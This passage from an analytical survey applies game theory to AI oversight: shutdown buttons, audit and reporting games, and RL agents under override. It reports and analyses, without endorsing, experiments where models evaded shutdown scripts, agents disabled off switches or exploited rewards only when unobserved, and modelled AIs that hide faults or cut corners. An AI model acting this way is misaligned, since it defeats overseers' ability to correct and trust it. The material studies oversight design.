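When the AI's information adds nothing to the human overseer's, the AI's request gives her no useful information, so she loses nothing by ignoring what it might mean, as long as she uses her own information well.

When the human overseer's information adds nothing to the AI's, her rule does not matter. Her approval is in effect noise, because it is unrelated to whether the action is good, given what the AI knows. Giving the AI better information does no harm under any fixed rule, because the AI faces an ordinary decision problem and can ignore any information it does not need.

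Better information for the human can do harm if she ignores the AI's policy. Garber and colleagues give an example with six equally likely situations. The human observes the row and the AI observes the column:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

Suppose the human can tell only whether she is in row 3. She refuses in row 3 and approves otherwise, because rows 1 and 2 average +0.25. The AI asks when it sees A and drops the action when it sees B, for an expected payoff of (1 + 2)/6 = 0.5. If she can tell all three rows apart, she also refuses in row 2, which averages −0.5. The AI then does best by always asking, and the payoff falls to (1 + 1)/6, or about 0.33, so an AI that could choose what she sees would have a reason to keep her less informed.

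A human who took the AI's policy into account could avoid the loss. If the AI asked only when it saw A, she should approve in row 2, and the payoff would stay at 0.5. But the pair of policies worth 0.33 is also an equilibrium, because she is right to refuse in row 2 as long as the AI always asks, and the AI is right to always ask as long as she refuses there. The theorem that information does no harm therefore requires the two of them to find the best pair of policies, which is more than the human responding sensibly to the AI.

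Better information can also make the AI ask less often. Garber and colleagues show this with a version of the file game that has three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely kinds of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

A user who sees only the first digit of the version refuses on 1.0 and 1.1, whichever code the assistant asks about, and approves on 2.0. The assistant always asks, and the payoff is 1. (The paper's appendix gives 2/3 at one point, but its diagram has the correct figure.) If the user sees the full version number, then in the best pair of strategies she approves on 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant runs code A without asking, and the payoff rises to 4/3.

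This result does not depend on a strategic user, since a user who ignores the assistant's policy follows the same rules. When the user knows the full version number, however, there is another equilibrium, in which the assistant asks only about code A and runs code B without asking, and the user approves if the version is 1.0 or 2.0. The payoff is 5/6, less than when she knew only the first digit. Garber and colleagues calculate 5/6 as the value of the assistant's best reply to the user's rule, but they do not say that this rule is also her best reply to the assistant.

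Making the AI less informed does not reliably make it ask more, either. In another example, an assistant offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code, which helps novices more than experts. If the assistant can distinguish few, some and many bugs, it asks when there are few or some, and the payoff is 11/6. If it cannot tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few, and the payoff is 5/3.

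Communication raises similar problems. In the File Deletion Game, if the assistant could name the type of code, the user could approve exactly the code that works on her system, for a payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. If she kept approving only on version 2.0, whatever the assistant told her, she would get at most 1.75, which the assistant would achieve by running legacy code without asking. If she instead told the assistant her version, it could reach 2 without asking for approval, and she would need only a fixed habit of reporting truthfully.

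An AI that can send a few messages may ask less often than one that can send none. Garber and colleagues construct games in which an AI with three possible observations always asks if it cannot send messages. If it can send two different messages, it asks after two of the observations, sending a different message for each, and acts without asking after the third. With three messages, it can go back to always asking. The printed example has a small flaw. With two messages, the AI could get the same payoff of 39/4 by always asking and using one message for two of the observations. Raising one of the payoffs slightly would break the tie.

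Garber and colleagues also prove that finding a jointly best pair of policies in these games is hard. Deciding whether some pair reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. The calculation is easy if the human ignores the AI's policy.

### Buttons with a given probability of being pressed

Other shutdown models leave out the human's reasons for pressing the button. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines an influential model that Elliott Thornley published in 2024. In this model, the probability that the shutdown button is pressed is *g* if the agent leaves it alone, a lower number *f* if the agent tries to prevent the press, and a higher number *h* if the agent tries to cause it.

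Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and do not depend on which other options are available. The agent prefers higher chances of better outcomes and is indifferent to shifts in probability between outcomes it likes equally. It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards. It cares about interfering with the button only because of what follows.

Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent pressing, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it. Suppose an AI gets 10 if nobody presses the button and 0 if somebody does, and that *f*, *g* and *h* are 10%, 30% and 90%. Preventing pressing then has an expected value of 9, leaving the button alone has 7, and causing pressing has 1.

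Here the person at the button is a fixed-rule overseer, since her probability of pressing depends on what the AI does but not on what she expects of it. Suppose instead that an overseer who knows that her AI tampers with buttons checks the wiring and presses at the first sign of trouble:

| What the overseer expects | Chance of pressing if the AI leaves the button alone | Chance of pressing if it tampers |
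|---|---|---|
| An AI that leaves the button alone | 30% | 10% |
| An AI that tampers | 70% | 40% |

Tampering lowers the chance that the overseer presses the button in both rows, so Thornley's theorem applies in each. An AI that decides case by case, taking the overseer's expectations as given, will tamper. It gets 6 once she knows this, but would get 7 if she knew that it always left the button alone. Training that let overseers adjust to each policy would therefore favour leaving the button alone.

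The theorem is still right that an AI that wants to keep running prefers a lower chance of the overseer pressing the shutdown button. Whether tampering lowers that chance depends on how the overseer reacts to the AI's policy. If she never finds out about the tampering, or cannot do anything about it, the original prediction is still correct.

The overseer may also be less likely to press the shutdown button when the AI does its job well, because she has less reason to stop it. Thorstad requires that a safe agent not try to prevent shutdown requests, but drops Thornley's requirement that it not cause them, because an AI whose actions would lead to catastrophe should perhaps encourage its own shutdown. A low probability of pressing could result from the AI earning the overseer's trust or from its tampering with the shutdown mechanism, for example by cutting a wire, and distinguishing the two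 requires a model of why she presses.

Thorstad doubts that such results show that catastrophic AI systems would be hard to shut down. One example is a dog that picks up something disgusting in the street and drops it when told to. Other things being equal, the dog would prefer to eat it, but it no longer prefers this once it has been asked to let go.

In some experiments, the shutdown does come from outside. Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, evaded shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance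 in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. These experiments test whether a model obeys a shutdown that is already coming, but not whether it would try to stop a person from ordering one, because a script cannot be persuaded.

### A shutdown command that arrives from outside

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* also takes the human's command, "shut down" or "stay on", as given. The robot can then keep to her current plan, block the shutdown, cause one, or hand the decision back to her. The paper's question is what utility function would stop the robot from ever blocking a shutdown she wants or causing one she does not want.

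The paper assumes that the value of shutting down and the value of the task do not depend on each other, as with an emergency stop. The robot's utility is then the sum of one term for being on or off and another for the task. If the on-or-off term always favours staying on, the robot will sometimes block shutdowns, and if it always favours being off, the robot will sometimes cause them. The paper proves that the robot can meet both requirements in every case only if the on-or-off term depends on the command.

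One solution is to give the robot a bonus for obeying the command. If blocking a shutdown could gain at most 8 on the task, a bonus of 10 makes the robot comply. But with three such tasks at stake, blocking could gain 24, and the robot resists. A larger finite bonus fails in the same way when enough is at stake, while an infinite one would make all obedient actions equally good, so the robot could not choose between them. The paper instead uses a *lexicographic* utility, which ranks options first by obedience and uses the task only to break ties, as a dictionary looks at the second letter only when the first letters match.

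The robot may have trouble learning from examples that the command takes priority. If the data records whether people preferred shutdown but not what they had commanded, the robot learns whichever preference was more common and applies it to everyone. The paper therefore suggests building in this priority and having the robot learn only the preferences about the task.

An obedient robot of this kind obeys whatever the human's reason for issuing the command, so it still obeys if the command depends on its policy. This doesn't protect her from manipulation, just as obedience didn't in the chatbot example. Suppose we add an earlier move in which the robot can talk to her, and suppose the task is worth 8 if the robot stays on and 0 if it shuts down. The robot will obey either command, so it prefers the command that makes the task worth more. It will therefore take any chance to talk her into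 saying "stay on", however small the gain. The original model avoids this because the robot has no move before the command and the task is worth the same whether the robot is on or off. The paper acknowledges, citing Thornley, that an agent planning over time might accept a loss now to be able to manipulate the button later.

It also attributes the results of the Partially Observable Off-Switch Game to the human and the AI having different beliefs about the world, and suggests that solving this will require ideas from the theory of coalitions. In the File Deletion Game, however, the two sides start with the same beliefs and share a payoff. Their beliefs come to differ only because each sees something the other doesn't, and their remaining difficulty is to coordinate.

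### The Oversight Game

In *The Oversight Game*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, the AI chooses whether to act ("play") or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. Both choose simultaneously at each step of a task, while a trained system with frozen parameters proposes the actions. The human can intervene only if the AI asks and she oversees, so safety depends on the AI's willingness to ask.

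The main guarantee rests on two assumptions. The game has to be a *Markov potential game*, in which a single function Φ of both policies tracks everyone's incentives. If either player changes policy alone, that player's expected total reward changes by exactly as much as Φ. The values of the AI and the human can then be written as

$$V^{AI}=\Phi(\pi_{AI},\pi_H)+U^{AI}(\pi_H),\qquad V^{H}=\Phi(\pi_{AI},\pi_H)+U^{H}(\pi_{AI})$$

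so each player's private term depends only on the other's policy. The *ask-burden* assumption adds that the human's private term does not fall when the AI switches from asking to playing. In other words, she does not enjoy being asked for its own sake.

If the AI switches from "ask" to "play" in one state and is no worse off, then Φ has not fallen, because the AI's private term has not changed. The human's private term has not fallen either, so the AI's added autonomy does not make her worse off.

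The proof holds the human's policy fixed, but the guarantee can still hold if she reacts to the new AI. If her old policy was a best response to the old AI, keeping it would leave her no worse off than before, and adjusting it to the new AI can only improve her position. If her old policy was poor, however, the theorem compares the AI's autonomy with poor oversight.

The rewards in Overman and Bayati's first experiment illustrate this. Both players lose 50 if the AI does something unsafe, 0.1 if it asks and 0.1 if the human oversees. Consider a single dangerous step, at which oversight would prevent the harm:

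| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| AI asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

It is an equilibrium for the AI to ask and the human to oversee, but also for the AI to play and the human to trust. If the human always trusts, asking only wastes 0.1. The theorem is correct that she is no worse off if the AI stops asking, although the two of them are 49.8 below what they could achieve. A modeller who represented her habit of trusting as a chance node would predict that the AI never asks, and the human would then have no reason to start overseeing. Raising the penalty to 5,000 would not help, because neither player can prevent the harm alone.

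Overman and Bayati prove that when the two share a reward of this form and some safe pair of policies exists, there is a safe pair with the lowest possible cost of asking and overseeing. Neither player can reduce that cost alone without making the pair unsafe. A good equilibrium therefore exists, but standard results for potential games guarantee only that players who each improve their own policy in small steps will approach some equilibrium, which could be the bad one.

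At the dangerous step, the AI gains from asking if the human oversees more than 0.1/50, or 0.2%, of the time, and the human gains from overseeing if the AI asks more than 0.2% of the time. It helps if the learners start by asking and overseeing about half the time, because both rates are then far above this threshold.

Overman and Bayati started their learners near that level on a simulated 10-by-12 grid. They first trained a system to reach a goal along dirt paths, then put lava on the paths in three places. Left alone, the system walked through all three. The simulated human could recognise danger but did not know the way, so her corrections were random safe moves. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, while the rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28.2%.

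They then used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant carries out tasks with software tools and the user's instructions leave out something important. In one, a user asks the assistant to make a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying what to buy or how much. Two copies of a language model with 30.5 billion parameters learned the roles of AI and human from a shared reward. Over ten training runs, their average reward on 30 scenarios kept back for testing rose from about −20 to 8.4.

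| | AI asks | "Human" oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Risky steps | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe steps | 3.9% | 2.7% |

The language model playing the human learned alongside the AI, so its rule adapted as the AI's policy changed. The experiment shows that two such learners can reach the good equilibrium when they share a reward and both see the same situation. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real human overseers to future work. A person who had stopped checking before training began would start much closer to the equilibrium in which the AI never asks.

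## How do the models differ when the human audits and corrects?

In the shutdown games, the human and the AI mostly shared a payoff, so their problem was coordination. People audit when they suspect interests differ. An AI that gains by skipping part of a job benefits from knowing when it will not be audited, and its auditor benefits from auditing only when the AI has skipped something. Whatever predictable rules the two follow, one of them would gain by switching to another. A model with a fixed audit rate and a model with a strategic auditor can therefore give different answers, even on whether a heavier penalty reduces misconduct.

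### An audit game

Suppose an AI does a long series of software jobs. On each job it either complies with its instructions or cuts a corner, for instance by leaving out a security check. The human decides whether to audit the job before she knows which the AI did. An audit lowers her payoff by 1 and always catches a cut corner in time to prevent any harm. A cut corner that she misses lowers her payoff by 5. The AI gets 2 for a cut corner that she misses, −4 for one that she catches and 0 for complying. The table gives the human's payoff first.

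| | Human audits | Human does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| AI complies | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| AI cuts a corner | −1, −4 | −5, 2 |

If the human has so far audited half of all jobs, a modeller might put that rate into a chance node. Cutting a corner then gives the AI 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 4 = −1 on average, so the AI should always comply. But if the AI always complies, the human loses 1 on each audit and finds nothing. If she notices this, she will stop auditing. The AI will then do best to cut every corner, so she will do best to audit every job, and the AI will go back to complying.

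The game does have an equilibrium, but both players randomise in it. If she audits a share *q* of jobs, cutting a corner gives the AI

$$2(1-q)-4q=2-6q$$

which is zero when *q* is one third. If the AI cuts corners on a share *c* of jobs, an audit saves her 5*c* on average and costs 1, so she is indifferent when *c* is one fifth. In equilibrium she therefore audits one job in three and the AI cuts corners on one job in five. The AI gets 0 and she gets −1, which is worse than the −0.5 that the fixed-rate model predicted for her.

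More generally, let *g* be the AI's gain from an unnoticed corner, *p* its penalty for one that she catches, *k* the cost of an audit and *h* the harm from an unnoticed corner. Provided that *k* is less than *h*, the equilibrium rates are

$$q^*=\frac{g}{g+p}\qquad\text{and}\qquad c^*=\frac{k}{h}$$

Each player's rate depends only on the other's payoffs, because it has to leave the other indifferent.

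This makes the equilibrium audit rate awkward to use in a chance node. If the human audits at a fixed rate of exactly one third, the AI gets 0 whatever it does, so a model that contains only the human's rule cannot predict how often the AI cuts corners. At 33% the AI should always cut corners and at 34% it never should, so a modeller who measured the human's behaviour almost perfectly could still predict either extreme. The AI's equilibrium rate of one in five comes from the human's incentives, which a chance node leaves out.

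### A heavier penalty

Suppose the developer raises the AI's penalty from 4 to 8, and a modeller assumes that the human keeps auditing a quarter of all jobs. Cutting a corner used to give the AI an expected payoff of 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 4 = 0.5, but now gives it −0.5, so the AI switches from always cutting corners to never cutting them. In equilibrium, however, the AI cuts corners as often as before and the human audits less.

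| | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Audit rate fixed at one quarter** | | |
| AI cuts corners | Always | Never |
| Human's payoff | −4 | −0.25 |
| **Equilibrium** | | |
| AI cuts corners | 1 job in 5 | 1 job in 5 |
| Human audits | 1 job in 3 | 1 job in 5 |
| Human's payoff | −1 | −1 |

With the heavier penalty, she needs fewer audits to make corner-cutting unprofitable. But she also misses more of the corners that the AI still cuts, so the share of jobs with unnoticed corner-cutting rises from 13.3% to 16%. The resulting loss exactly offsets what she saves on audits.

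The models also imply different reforms. Suppose better software halves the cost of an audit. In the chance-node model, the audit rate stays fixed at one quarter, so the AI's behaviour doesn't change. In the strategic model's equilibrium, corner-cutting falls from one job in five to one in ten, because a cheaper audit is worthwhile for the human even when the AI cuts corners less often.

### The Robinson Crusoe fallacy

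The surprising result about penalties comes from a political science paper, *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989), which contrasts two decisions. Deciding whether to stay at home without an umbrella because it may rain is a problem for decision theory, since rain is a chance event. Deciding whether to speed when the police may be patrolling is part of a game, since the police also have reasons for what they do. Tsebelis uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating the police like the rain.

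*Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002) recounts that Gary Becker suggested in 1968 that the best law enforcement would combine the highest possible penalties with the lowest possible chance of catching anyone. Tsebelis objects that when a game has no equilibrium in predictable strategies, changing one player's payoffs changes only the other player's equilibrium behaviour. A heavier penalty then affects how often the police enforce the law but not how often people break it. Tsebelis finds the same mistake in work on regulation, economic sanctions and organisations, and attributes it to a misuse of the concept of probability.

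The criticism applies to a modeller who doubles the penalty but keeps the audit rate at one quarter, unless the auditor is unaware of the new penalty.

A modeller who accepts Tsebelis's criticism has to derive the chance of being caught. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) takes account of that criticism and does this for theft. An officer divides a budget between patrolling and investigating, while civilians choose between producing and stealing. Officers and thieves both randomise their locations in equilibrium, so the probabilities of arrest and conviction are results of the model and change with the officer's incentives.

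### Do penalties really make no difference?

Tsebelis's critics mostly questioned his choice of game. In Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), William Bianco argued that the game should be repeated. Repetition could matter for audits, because a human who expects the AI to notice when she stops may keep auditing even when she finds nothing. Peter Ordeshook argued that two players were too few and that the original analysis contained technical errors, while Tsebelis defended his analysis. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, concluded that Tsebelis's result holds in some cases and fails in others.

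Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, identified two conditions for this result, one of which is that neither side moves first. If the human can commit to an audit rate first, the fixed-rule model is correct, and a rate just above one third (or one fifth under the heavier penalty) ensures that the AI complies.

The other condition is that the choices are all-or-nothing. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen give the example of a shopper who must buy 50 apples or none. A fall in the price may not change what this shopper buys, though someone who could buy apples singly might buy two or three.

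The audit game can be changed to show this. Let the AI choose what fraction *x* of the work to skip, for a gain of 2*x* − *x*², so that each further bit skipped is worth less than the last. If the human audits at rate *q*, the AI's expected penalty is *pqx*. Auditing costs her 5*q*², and skipped work that she misses costs her 5*x*(1 − *q*) on average. The best responses are then

$$x=1-\frac{pq}{2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad q=\frac{x}{2}$$

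With *p* = 4, the AI skips half of the work and the human audits a quarter of the time. With *p* = 8, the AI skips a third of the work and she audits a sixth of the time. The higher penalty now reduces misconduct, but by less than a fixed-rule model predicts. If the audit rate stayed at one quarter, the AI would skip nothing. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) likewise found that heavier punishment reduced both crime and inspection in laboratory inspection games, even though the subjects faced all-or-nothing choices.

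Tsebelis answered with two more models in *Penalty and Crime* (1993). In one, the police and the public each have private information, and in the other they have more than two options. In both models, penalties again change only what the police do. According to Franckx, Tsebelis attributed Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's different conclusion to their use of curved payoff functions.

Franckx tries to settle the dispute with a model in which a person can spend various amounts on obeying a rule, such as a pollution standard. An agency decides whether to inspect, but it cannot commit itself in advance and does not keep the fines. In the equilibria where both the person and the agency randomise, a small change in the fines does not change the person's behaviour, but a large one can change which amounts the person chooses between.

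Something similar happens if the AI in the original audit game can also cut a small corner. If the human misses a small corner, the AI gets 1 and she loses 2; if she catches it, the AI gets −4. When the penalty for large corners is 4, this option makes no difference, because large corners give the AI a higher expected payoff. Raising that penalty to 6 lowers the audit rate from one third to one quarter and changes nothing else. Raising it to 10 makes the AI give up large corners and cut small ones on half of all jobs, while the human audits one job in five. The AI's misconduct is then milder but more frequent, and the human's payoff is still −1.

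In an AI audit, the strict claim that penalties make no difference depends on whether the AI can cut corners by degrees, what an extra audit costs and whether the auditor can commit, so a modeller would have to check all three. In all these examples without commitment, though, the auditor audits less when the penalty rises, which a model with a fixed audit rate leaves out.

### Lucas's critique

An overseer does not have to randomise, or even be in equilibrium, for this kind of problem to arise. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, made the more general argument in 1976, about the statistical models that economists used to compare government policies. In such a model, the state of the economy $y_t$ changes according to

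$$y_{t+1}=F(y_t,x_t,\theta,\varepsilon_t)$$

where $x_t$ contains government policy and other outside influences, $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock, and economists estimate the fixed parameters $\theta$ from past data. To evaluate a policy, they insert it as $x_t$ and run the model forward.

Lucas objects that $F$ and $\theta$ summarise the decisions of consumers, workers and firms. If those people decide well, their decisions depend on what they expect the government to do. A new policy will therefore change $\theta$, and the simulation will use the wrong value. More data would not help, because the simulation would be wrong even if the economists knew the old value of $\theta$ exactly.

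One of Lucas's examples is inflation. Each seller sees the price in one market but cannot tell whether a rise comes from local demand or from a general rise in prices. The seller attributes part of any unexpected rise to local demand and produces more. Suppose sellers expect 2% inflation, attribute half of any surprise to local demand, and raise output by 1% for each percentage point they attribute to it. In a year with 4% inflation, output is then 1% above normal. A permanent rise in inflation to 4% would not keep output there, although data from such years suggest that it would. Once sellers expect 4%, there is no surprise and output returns to normal. The cheerful message from the AI with the overnight job loses its effect for the same reason.

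Lucas proposes replacing the fixed parameters with a function of the policy rule. If $\lambda$ describes that rule and $\eta_t$ is another random shock, the model becomes

$$x_t=G(y_t,\lambda,\eta_t),\qquad y_{t+1}=F(y_t,x_t,\theta(\lambda),\varepsilon_t)$$

In the audit game, $\lambda$ could be the AI's penalty and $\theta(\lambda)$ the human's audit rate, which is one third when the penalty is 4 and one fifth when it is 8. The modeller then has to find the whole function, not just its value at the current penalty.

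This argument assumes less than Tsebelis's. It assumes that the people subject to a policy adapt to it, but not that the policy is a best response to them. It therefore also covers an overseer who adapts to an AI that will not change after training.

Lucas accepts that models with outdated parameters can still forecast well in the short term, because people often adapt slowly. Similarly, an auditor's old rate may predict her behavior in her first few weeks with a new AI. But some changes have immediate effects. For example, when a government announces that a tax increase is temporary, people go on spending much as before instead of cutting back as they would for a permanent one.

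How predictably people respond to a change also depends on how they learn about it. Lucas expects people to respond unpredictably to an unannounced series of decisions, because they discover the pattern only gradually. If they understand a new rule from the start, there is some hope of predicting what they will do, so Lucas concludes that policymakers should explain their policies to citizens. Likewise, a developer has a better chance of predicting how auditors will respond to a new AI after telling them what has changed.

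### A reporting game

A human who corrects an AI's work can save effort by asking the AI where the faults are. Suppose 30% of its jobs contain a fault and the AI knows which ones. It can flag a job as faulty or leave it unflagged, and the human sees only whether there is a flag. Correcting a job lowers her payoff by 2, whether or not it has a fault, and leaving a fault uncorrected lowers her payoff by 10. The AI gets 1 if she leaves the job uncorrected and 0 if she corrects it. The table again gives her payoff first.

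| | She corrects only flagged jobs | She corrects everything |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags every fault | −0.6, 0.7 | −2, 0 |
| AI hides every fault | −3, 1 | −2, 0 |

If the AI flags honestly, the human should correct only the flagged jobs. A modeller who has watched her do this might put the rule into a chance node. The AI's best response to this rule is to flag nothing. It then gets 1 on every job, and she loses 0.3 × 10 = 3.

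The fixed-rule model correctly implies that the AI has a reason to hide faults, but it wrongly assumes that the human will go on trusting unflagged jobs after the flags have stopped. Correcting a job is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 2/10, or 20%. If she knows that the AI flags nothing, every job has a 30% chance of a fault, so she corrects everything. This is an equilibrium, provided that she would also correct a flagged job, because the AI then gets 0 whatever it reports.

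Honest flagging isn't an equilibrium. If the AI flags honestly, the human's best response is to leave unflagged jobs alone, so the AI gets 1 for hiding a fault and 0 for flagging it.

Partial honesty can't help her either. The AI prefers no correction whether the job is faulty or sound, so it always chooses a report that leads her to correct least often. In equilibrium, all the reports it uses must therefore lead her to correct equally often. Since 30% of all jobs are faulty, at least one of these reports must leave the chance of a fault at 30% or more. She corrects every job that comes with that report, so she must correct all the others too.

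Both players do worse as a result. If the AI flagged its faults honestly, she would get −0.6 instead of −2 and the AI would get 0.7 instead of 0. As in the overnight job, an AI that could commit to a reporting policy could gain her trust. But its best policy would be to flag only five twelfths of its faults. Then 20% of unflagged jobs would be faulty, just few enough that she would be willing to leave them alone. The AI would get 0.875 and she would still get −2.

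Giving the AI some concern for the human, by adding *w* times her payoff to its own, would also help. If she corrects only flagged jobs, the AI gets 1 − 10*w* for hiding a fault and −2*w* for flagging it, so honest flagging becomes an equilibrium once *w* is at least one eighth. This conflict did not arise in the off-switch games, where the AI's only payoff was the human's.

The human could also combine reports with audits. Suppose she can inspect an unflagged job, which lowers her payoff by 1, reveals any fault and lets her correct it at the usual loss of 2. The AI gets −4 if she finds a fault that it hid. In equilibrium it flags two thirds of its faults, and she corrects the flagged jobs and inspects one unflagged job in five. Inspecting just breaks even, because one unflagged job in eight is faulty and finding a fault saves her 8. She gets −1.4 and the AI gets 0.7. Audits make the reports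 useful, but they can't make the AI completely honest, because she would have no reason to inspect the work of an AI that hid nothing.

### Overriding an AI while it learns

In both games, the AI works out its best policy from the human's rule. Real systems learn their policies through training, and some training methods don't account for human correction. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies this for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

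Langlois and Everitt start from a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent sees the current state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with fixed probabilities. They add a function $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$, the probability that action *a* takes place in state *s* when the agent's policy is π. If nothing interferes, this is the policy's probability of choosing *a*. Otherwise, the function can represent a person who overrides dangerous actions, a filter that blocks them or a damaged motor. They call the result a *modified-action Markov decision process*.

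The human appears only as part of this function. Kenton and colleagues draw the override as a chance variable between the agent's decision and the next state, which makes clear that the agent cannot see the result of an override before deciding.

Some of the algorithms that Langlois and Everitt compare learn a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state. After every step, they move this value towards the reward *r* plus an estimate of what will follow in the next state *s′*, discounted by a factor γ. They estimate what will follow in different ways:

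$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Q-learning:}\quad & r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\\
\text{Virtual Sarsa:}\quad & r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')\ \text{ with } a' \text{ drawn from the policy } \pi\\
\text{Empirical Sarsa:}\quad & r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')\ \text{ with } a' \text{ drawn from } P_A
\end{aligned}$$

Q-learning updates its estimates using the best available next action, while Virtual Sarsa uses the next action the policy chooses. Neither accounts for the possibility that a human will step in. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually takes place, so it learns that some states lead to overrides.

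All three algorithms credit the reward to the action that took place. If a supervisor changes "exploit" to "abort", the bad result lowers the agent's estimate for aborting and leaves its estimate for exploiting unchanged. Empirical Sarsa therefore learns to avoid states where overrides are likely, but not to choose actions that escape an override in its current state.

Evolution strategies, by contrast, try out whole policies and keep the ones that earn the most reward, however they earn it. An agent trained this way can learn to avoid supervised states and also to disguise its policy.

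Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if nobody ever interfered, as long as every action still occurs from time to time in every state and virtual Sarsa settles on the actions it estimates to be most valuable. This generalises a 2016 result by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong about Q-learning and interruptions. It also corrects an earlier guess by Jan Leike and colleagues, who had seen Sarsa adapt to overrides while Q-learning did not, and suspected that the difference was whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is currently following. Virtual Sarsa learns about its current policy but does not adapt to overrides.

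Empirical Sarsa may have no policy to converge to. Langlois and Everitt construct an override that applies only if the policy chooses one particular action with certainty, and prove that no policy is then optimal according to the action values estimated from following it. The audit game similarly has no equilibrium when neither player randomises.

*Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, traces these differences to the causal assumptions built into each algorithm. A trained agent may lack an incentive that appears in the diagram of the true situation, because its algorithm in effect optimises a diagram without the override.

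Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms in a small environment they designed. An agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of what it chose. It can complete the task properly, which earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw in the reward, which earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If it reaches the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3.

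In all 100 training runs, each algorithm produced the behaviour in the table. The average rewards follow from the rules of the environment.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

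An agent that chose reality and completed the task properly everywhere would average a reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies scored higher by behaving well only in the simulation. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable, despite their low rewards, because the supervisor can easily see that something is wrong with the reward.

Ignoring interference also has a drawback. Langlois and Everitt also used two grid worlds from Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can pick up whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random. Agents trained with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Those trained with empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

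A designer can get both right by choosing which interference the agent learns from. If the training data record the move the drunken agent chose rather than the one it made, Q-learning treats the stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. This works only if the interference in each state depends solely on what the policy does in that state.

### What a strategic overrider would add

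The supervisor in the simulation experiment aborts the real task if the AI misbehaves in simulation. This rule is fixed, although it takes the AI's whole policy into account. The agents trained with evolution strategies succeed because she keeps trusting the test after they have learned to pass it.

A strategic supervisor who knew the AI's policy would realise that a pass meant nothing. If she preferred an aborted task to an exploited one, she would abort every real task. The AI would then do best to choose the simulation and exploit it, earning 0.6 on average. It would earn 1.8 if she trusted it to complete the real task and it did so properly. But once trusted, it could earn 3 by exploiting the real task instead of 2 by completing it, so honest work is not an equilibrium here, just as honest flagging was not one in the reporting game.

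Langlois and Everitt's function $P_A$ could include the human's reaction, since $P_A$ may depend on the AI's policy in any way. The modeller would have to work out that reaction from the human's goals and then write it into the function.

With Q-learning or virtual Sarsa, the human's reasons for overriding the AI don't affect what it learns, as long as she occasionally lets each action through, but they do affect how much work she has to do. Suppose that in the audit game she replaces any cut corner she catches with proper work, for which the AI gets the usual 0 and no penalty. A Q-learner that has cut corners a few times without being caught will value doing so at 2. The overrides don't lower this estimate, so it keeps trying. Her best response is to audit every job, which lowers her payoff by 1 each time, the same as she loses in the equilibrium with an AI that adapts to her audits.

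## Where can the overseer's probabilities come from?

In the audit game, the AI should comply if it expects the human to audit more than one job in three and cut corners if it expects fewer. To predict the AI's choice, a modeller therefore needs a probability that the human will audit. Tsebelis objected to treating the police like the rain, but one can accept this objection and still believe that there is a 50% chance of meeting a patrol. Since the early 1980s, statisticians and game theorists have argued about whether a player may just hold such a belief or must derive it from the other player's rationality.

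### May a player put a probability on another player's choice?

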